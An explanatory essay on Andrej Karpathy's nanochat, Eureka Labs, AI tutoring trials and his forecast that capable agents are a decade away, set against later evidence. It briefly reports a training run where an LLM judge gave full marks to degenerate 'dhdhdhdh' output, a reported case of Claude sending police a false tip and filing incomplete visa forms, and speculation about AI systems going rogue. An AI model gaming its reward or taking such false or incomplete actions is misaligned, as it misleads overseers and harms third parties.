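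These programs all stop at a model that continues text. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) covers every step of building a chatbot in about 8,000 lines: splitting text into tokens, pretraining, fine-tuning on conversations, testing, and a web page for chatting with the model. Karpathy wrote most of it by hand because he found coding agents little help with such unusual code. The first version took just under four hours to train on a machine with eight H100 chips, which cost about $24 an hour, hence the slogan "The best ChatGPT that $100 can buy."

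That is a low standard, and the model, which has about 560 million weights, is useful mainly for study. Willison (2026), in *43 posts tagged "andrej-karpathy"*, describes asking a copy about dogs and getting a reply written as if by a veterinary doctor who had worked with over 1,000 of them. A student who has just built the model is well placed to see why it produces false statements.

### The falling price of GPT-2

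In January 2026, nanochat trained a model that matched the largest GPT-2 in 3.04 hours, for about $73. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy (2026) compares this with about $43,000 in 2019, the cost of running 32 of Google's chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip per hour. The price fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 60% a year.

The $43,000 is an estimate based on rental prices and a Reddit thread, not on OpenAI's accounts. The $73 covers one successful training run but none of the experiments that led to it. "The level of GPT-2" means an equal score on CORE, a combined measure over 22 tests. The gap between the two costs is so large that these caveats don't affect the comparison much.

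Karpathy attributes the lower price to better chips, software, training methods and data, without saying how much each contributed. When nanochat launched in October 2025, beating GPT-2 took about 12 hours and cost about $290 on the same kind of machine, so changes to the code and data alone cut the price about fourfold in three and a half months. By June 2026, *nanochat* put the price at about $48 for two hours, partly thanks to autoresearch. Students can also experiment on a much smaller model that trains in five minutes for about $2.

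Additions from the race for speed make the program cheaper to run but give beginners more to understand. One user wrote under Karpathy's January post that the network became more awkward as a base for experiments the further it moved from the standard design. An added set of weights called value embeddings had broken the user's own modifications.

### Eureka Labs and the course that never came

Karpathy meant nanochat to be the final project of a course. In July 2024, Eureka Labs announced that it was building "a new kind of school that is AI native". The company's example of an ideal education was studying physics with Feynman at your side, but it noted that great teachers are scarce and can't tutor eight billion people. It planned to have a human expert still design each course and an AI teaching assistant guide students through it.

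The first product would be LLM101n, an undergraduate course in which students train a smaller version of such an assistant. Its 17-chapter outline starts with letter pairs and micrograd, moves on to attention, faster training, fine-tuning and RL, and ends with a web app that writes and illustrates stories. Eureka Labs planned to put the materials online and to have groups of students take the course together, some in person.

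The outline carries a notice that the course "does not yet exist". Good First Issue's *karpathy repositories* dates the last change to 1 August 2024, two weeks after the company's launch. More than 37,000 people have starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub, so there was plenty of interest in the course. In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel that he was still building it, and that he still had to hire teaching assistants and write much of the material between the basics and nanochat. Goldman (2025), in *Want to build your own chatbot for $100?*, reported nanochat as a release for the company, and it seems to be the main thing the company delivered. Neither the full course nor the AI teaching assistant appears to have come out.

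In his post about joining Anthropic, printed in VentureBeat's *Andrej Karpathy announces he's joining Anthropic*, Karpathy promises to return to education but doesn't mention Eureka Labs. In June, the company's website still showed only the 2024 announcement. Karpathy doesn't seem to have said that the company has closed, so it is probably fairest to call it dormant.

The move fits poorly with what he had told Patel seven months earlier. Asked why he wasn't doing AI research, he said that the labs' progress seemed to some extent inevitable, and that he could add more through education than through an incremental improvement at a lab. His biggest fear was that AI would push people aside, and he wanted them to become more capable too. He has since said he moved because the next few years at the frontier would be especially formative, which is a reason to go but doesn't rebut his earlier argument.

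### What a tutor does

By October 2025 Karpathy had also put off the AI half of the plan. He had been learning Korean, first alone with material from the internet, then in a class of about ten, and finally with a private tutor. After a short conversation, the tutor knew what he did and didn't understand. She kept giving him work that was neither too easy nor too hard, so only his own ability to learn held him back. He said no LLM came close to this, and that he was waiting for one that could.

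In the meantime he planned more conventional courses, which experts would write with AI doing much of the routine work. AI assistants might later answer students' basic questions. The best version would be a full-time, in-person school, with a cheaper online version for everyone else.

Karpathy expects people to keep learning even if AI can do all the work. He points out that people still go to the gym, although machines can lift heavy things, because exercise is fun, keeps them healthy and makes them more attractive. He also cites aristocrats and the ancient Greeks, some of whom used their free time to develop their minds and bodies. He thinks most people give up on learning because the material is too hard or too dull for them, and that a good enough tutor would fix that.

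The gym comparison also gives a reason for doubt, since many people who no longer need to lift anything don't exercise. Aristocrats gained status from learning, and that incentive might disappear if everyone had a perfect tutor. Karpathy concedes that education is "a losing game" in the long run as a way of keeping people in control of AI, so his case for it rests mostly on what learning does for the learner.

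### Objections and trials

In August 2024, Annette Vee, who studies writing and computing at the University of Pittsburgh, objected to plans like Eureka Labs' in an article for The Conversation, *AI pioneers want bots to replace human teachers – here's why that's unlikely*. She was concerned about students' privacy and about losing the personal connection between teacher and student. The privacy problem grows as tutoring software improves, because software that adapts to students has to keep track of what they get wrong. Karpathy, whose own best example of teaching was a person, planned to keep a human teacher, but mainly to design the course, and students would have spent much of their time with software.

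Trials of other AI tutors have had mixed results, and the design seems to matter a great deal. Greg Kestin and colleagues tested one with 194 students in a Harvard physics course and published the results in 2025 as *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*. Each student took one lesson at home with the AI tutor and another in a class where students worked on problems together. The typical learning gain from the AI lesson was more than twice as large, and students usually spent less time on it. The teachers had written the sequence of questions, given the model worked solutions, and told it to go one step at a time without giving away the full answer.

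The Harvard trial suggests that Karpathy may have set too high a standard for when an AI tutor is worth building, but it doesn't refute him. It compared the AI tutor with a good class, while he was comparing LLMs with an excellent private tutor. The Harvard tutor also followed a course that people had laid out in advance, much as Eureka Labs had proposed. The trial covered only two lessons, and the students took the tests straight afterwards, so it can't show how much they remembered later.

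Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that a badly designed tool can do harm. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, also from 2025, they divided nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students into three groups for maths practice. One group had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, one had a tutoring version, and one had only books and notes. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse in an exam without the tool. Many had just asked it for the answers, which is the copying and pasting that Karpathy forbids.

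The tutoring version gave hints instead of answers, and teachers had supplied it with the correct solutions and common mistakes. Compared with the students without AI, its users did 127% better in practice and about as well in the exam. The safeguards largely removed the harm but didn't raise exam scores. The trial doesn't show which safeguard was responsible, because the ordinary chatbot both gave answers away and often got them wrong.

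The Harvard tutor and the Turkish tutoring version both held back full answers and worked from solutions that teachers had supplied. Karpathy also recommends holding back answers, because he wants students to try a problem before they see the solution. Neither trial tested a teaching assistant from Eureka Labs, which seems never to have released one.

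## The argument that capable agents are about a decade away

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview released on 17 October 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy why he expected a "decade of agents" when others in the industry were calling 2025 the year of agents. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, and Karpathy meant one that you would employ like an intern. He said nobody employed Claude or OpenAI's Codex that way because they didn't work well enough. He thought fixing their problems would take about ten years.

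When Patel asked why ten years and not one or fifty, Karpathy said that, averaging it out, "it just feels like a decade to me". He based this intuition on about 15 years in the field watching how people's predictions turned out, and on his sense that the remaining problems were solvable but hard.

AGI in Patel's title stands for artificial general intelligence, which Karpathy takes to mean a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. That is a much higher bar than an intern. He blurred that distinction in a long post on X soon afterwards, where he described the goal as something you would rather hire than a person for an arbitrary job. In the same post he called his timeline "five to ten times pessimistic", which Fortune (2025) took as a comparison with many public predictions. On that reading, those predictions were for one or two years. He thought ten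 years was optimistic by any other standard.

Some of the disagreement is about what "agent" means. Willison (2025) had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before he published a post also titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He uses "agent" for an LLM that runs tools in a loop, and good coding agents of that kind already existed. He agreed that agents able to replace an employee and learn on the job weren't coming in 2025. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, applied Karpathy's own standard and still thought a decade "seems like an eternity", though he found the figure less strange if Karpathy really meant AGI.

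### Ghosts that forget

Karpathy says AI labs are building "ghosts" rather than animals. A zebra can run a few minutes after birth because evolution built in the ability. An LLM starts by imitating what people have put on the internet, so Karpathy expects its strengths and weaknesses to differ from an animal's. He was responding to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who wants AI to learn from experience as animals do.

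Karpathy thinks continual learning is the most important ability that agents lack. People form memories during the day, and he supposes that sleep moves some of them into the brain's lasting connections. An LLM, by contrast, starts each session with an empty context window and the same weights as before. He imagines a fix in which the model reviews the day's work, makes practice examples from it and trains a small set of extra weights for each user.

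Patel compared the two kinds of memory by how much storage each uses per token. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights hold about 0.07 bits per training token. In the context window, the same model uses about 320 kilobytes per token, about 35 million times as much.

Training a model on its own reflections is also difficult because they vary too little. Karpathy says ChatGPT has only about three jokes. If you ask an LLM ten times for its thoughts on a chapter, each answer looks fine, but all ten are nearly the same, and a model that trains on too much of this gets worse. Karpathy also thinks LLMs remember too much, which makes them rely on familiar text. He would like a "cognitive core" of perhaps a billion weights that can reason and looks up most facts. Mowshowitz doubts that knowledge and thinking can be separated so easily, since a person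 who knew far less would also think less well.

Mowshowitz's better objection is that a model may not need to change its weights to learn. It could keep what it learns in a long context window, with good notes, and he thought the labs had hardly tried this. He also expected the labs to fix models' problems with operating a computer, another ability Karpathy said was missing, fairly quickly. Patel was closer to Karpathy. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he had blamed missing abilities rather than old-fashioned managers for the slow uptake of LLMs in large companies. Notes probably work well for facts such as a client's preferences, but less well for skills that people can't put into words.

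### One mark for the whole attempt

Karpathy calls RL "terrible", though he thinks everything before it was worse. Suppose a model tries a maths problem 100 times and gets it right three times. In its basic form, known as the policy gradient, training changes the weights w in the direction

Δw ∝ (1/N) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − b) Σₜ ∇ log p(yᵢₜ)

N is the number of attempts, Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and b is the average reward. The term p(yᵢₜ) is the probability the model gave to token t of that attempt, and ∇ log p(yᵢₜ) is the change in the model's weights that would make the token more likely. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is 0.03. Every token in the three successful attempts therefore gets a multiplier of +0.97, and every token in the other 97 gets −0.03.

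A successful attempt may include mistaken steps, which training reinforces as strongly as the step that solved the problem, while a failed attempt may have been correct up to the last line. Karpathy calls this way of training "sucking supervision through a straw". A person would review the solution and work out which parts had helped.

The errors partly cancel out. If a bad habit appears in one of the three successes and in 60 of the 97 failures, its total weight is roughly 0.97 − 60 × 0.03 = −0.83, so training discourages it. RL can learn from this crude signal, but it needs many attempts. That is a serious problem for an agent whose task takes a week, because each attempt is slow and a single mark covers far more steps.

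Labs have tried using another LLM to mark each step. Karpathy described a training run in which the scores suddenly became perfect because the solutions had started to trail off into "dhdhdhdh" and the LLM judge gave this full marks. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but the new judge will have other blind spots. Karpathy thought that LLM training needed three to five more big ideas. Mowshowitz thought the problem looked very solvable and joked that he would try for $100 million. Neither had a method to show, so both relied on intuition on this point.

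### Code unlike the code online

Karpathy had just finished nanochat, and coding agents had been little help. When eight chips train a model together, each computes gradients from its own share of the data, and the chips then combine them. Programmers normally use a ready-made PyTorch component for this, but Karpathy had written his own routine, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard component. They also added error handling he didn't want and used outdated functions.

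The agents did better when Karpathy had them rewrite part of the program in Rust, a language he was fairly new to. There is plenty of Rust code online, and he had a Python version he understood and tests to check the result.

Forecasts of very fast progress usually assume that AI will soon automate AI research, which involves a lot of code that nobody has written before. Karpathy agreed with Patel that this was one reason his own timelines were longer. Mowshowitz accepted it as evidence for longer timelines, but suspected that Karpathy had unusually high standards and worked on problems unusually hard for LLMs.

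### The march of nines

In about 2014, a friend at Waymo took Karpathy for a drive around Palo Alto in a self-driving car, and it went perfectly. He thought the technology was nearly ready. He learned otherwise over five years at Tesla, and he now describes the work as a "march of nines". A demo might work 90% of the time, and each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. He thinks his team got through two or three nines in those five years.

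A simple illustration shows why the later nines matter for agents. If a task has 100 steps, any mistake ruins it and mistakes are independent, the chance of success is the reliability of one step multiplied by itself 100 times:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

An agent that gets 99% of steps right would fail most long tasks if any mistake ruined the whole task. But real agents can often notice and fix their mistakes. If an agent fixes nine out of ten, the share of steps that end up right rises from 99% to 99.9%, even though it makes just as many mistakes.

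Patel objected that much of the time in developing self-driving cars was spent on basic perception and common sense, which LLMs now provide from the start. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this LLMs provide, since they still have many gaps. He also rejected the idea that mistakes in software do little harm. A security hole can expose the personal data of millions of people, and an agent writes code so fast that even a rare mistake will soon occur.

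The march of nines describes how much work is left, but not how many years it will take, since labs that do twice as much work in a year should get through the nines twice as fast. Karpathy's forecast therefore also relies on his expectation that the next ten years will change AI about as much as the last ten did. He had once updated a 1989 neural network for reading handwritten digits with 33 years of better methods, which halved its errors. To get further, he needed ten times as much data and longer training. He concluded that progress needs everything to improve together. Mowshowitz thought the pace of progress might be their fundamental disagreement. He saw no reason to expect the old pace, because investment had grown enormously and AI was already helping to build better AI.

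### Growth at 2%, and who stays in control

Karpathy expects AI to change the economy just as smoothly. He looked for the effect of computers and the iPhone in GDP figures and couldn't find it, because people adopted them so gradually. He thinks AI will also blend into the trend of roughly 2% growth a year. In his view, an intelligence explosion has been under way for decades, and compilers and search engines are part of it.

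Patel replied that AI that can do a person's job is itself labour, and that billions of extra workers would start companies and invent things. Hong Kong and Shenzhen had grown by more than 10% a year for decades when they had many capable people and room to catch up. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, and one growing at 20% doubles in less than four. Karpathy answered that computers already did work that people used to do, and growth hadn't jumped.

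Karpathy's numbers make his forecast of 2% growth harder to defend. He guessed that people could do 10% to 20% of the economy's work from home on a computer. If AI doubled the output of a 15% share over ten years and changed nothing else, GDP would be 15% higher, which adds about 1.4 percentage points a year to growth. Growth could stay at 2% only if AI spread more slowly than that, or if it replaced growth from other sources.

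When Karpathy said a jump in growth had no precedent, Patel pointed to the Industrial Revolution, when growth went from about 0.2% to 2% without any single decisive invention. Karpathy questioned the early records but said he was open to persuasion. Patel has the better argument, although the change he cited took generations.

Even if change is gradual, Karpathy thinks the most likely outcome is that people put AI systems everywhere, fewer and fewer people understand them, and society slowly loses control. Patel objected that understanding and control are different, since a president can have great power and little understanding. Karpathy expects people to lose both. He imagines many competing systems, some of which go rogue while others fight them off. Each might still act for some person or company, but society as a whole could end up with results that nobody wanted.

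### Coding agents since December 2025

Karpathy's view of coding agents changed within months. In February 2026 he wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with some caveats (quoted by Willison). In March he told the podcast No Priors that he spent 16 hours a day directing agents. He hadn't written any code in months, according to *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026). In *Sequoia Ascent 2026* (2026), his write-up of an April talk, he describes LLMs as having crossed a new threshold.

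The podcaster Rob Wiblin says that Karpathy "completely reversed his view". That is fair for coding agents, but Karpathy doesn't seem to have given a new estimate for when an agent could be employed like an intern, or to have said that he stands by the old one. He could consistently believe that agents now write most of his code and that one able to work as an intern is still years away. His recent statements also call for care because he has worked for Anthropic since May. When he wrote in June that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap", he was describing his employer's model, Claude Fable 5.

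Autoresearch, which he published in March, is a more direct test of what he had said in October. Karpathy writes instructions in English, and a coding agent then works through a loop:

1. It thinks of a change to the code that trains a small language model, and makes it.
2. It trains the model for a fixed time, five minutes in the published version.
3. It checks how well the model predicts text that it hasn't seen.
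4. It keeps the change if the score has improved, goes back to the previous version if not, and starts again.

Karpathy let it run on nanochat, the program that agents had kept misunderstanding five months earlier. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it ran about 700 experiments in two days. Karpathy found that about 20 of the changes it tried also helped a larger model, and together cut that model's training time by 11%.

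This greatly weakens his point about unfamiliar code. It is weaker evidence against his march of nines argument, because only about 3% of the experiments produced a change worth keeping. That rate was good enough because a failed experiment took only a few minutes, was detected automatically, and could be undone. An intern who sends the wrong contract to a client can't undo the mistake by going back to the previous version.

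### AI that speeds up AI research

METR found that Anthropic develops AI about twice as fast as it did a year earlier, which challenges Karpathy's assumption of a steady pace. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the human researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

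Progress in AI comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If only the methods have sped up, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, then

speed of finding methods = √(work × computing power)

If computing power stays the same, the researchers' work has to increase by the square of the speedup, or by a factor of four to nine. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12, which is consistent with Cotra's estimate. But METR (2026) had said in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

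In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast much faster progress than Karpathy does. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which is known for AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. They now think that by some point in 2027, a company would probably rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. If they are right, capable agents will arrive about two years after Karpathy said they were a decade away.

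They relied on METR's assessment more than on any other evidence, and its estimates vary widely. Lorica reports that the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when other labs' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR saw nothing that would stop the acceleration from continuing, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

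Even the low estimates are above one, so the assumption that AI will keep progressing at its old pace looks weak. Other forecasters have made a similar mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

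### What still separates an agent from an intern

Tests on long tasks show that agents are improving fast but are still far from reliable. In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could do software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because there were too few long tasks to measure it well. These figures are for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time, and few employers would accept that failure rate from an intern. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were getting harder to measure.

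Agents also make kinds of mistakes that success rates don't capture. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and had submitted incomplete visa applications on a State Department website, according to *The Wire* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's daily digest of AI news. The incidents happened during tests and internal use. They don't show how often agents make such mistakes, but they support Karpathy's view that software which acts in the world needs something like the reliability of a self-driving car.

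Agents have become better at remembering, mainly by keeping notes. The version of autoresearch that Shopify's chief executive released saves its progress in a file, so a later session can pick up where the last one stopped. In October 2025 Karpathy wanted LLMs to have a scratchpad they could edit themselves, and the file is a modest version of one. But the model's weights stay the same, so it still lacks the lasting learning that he compared to sleep.

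The economic effect is harder to judge after only a year. AI Forecast Ledger also lists a study, covered by Ars Technica in October, which found that coding agents led to more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review all the code. If that is typical, companies will gain little from faster agents until they can safely review less.
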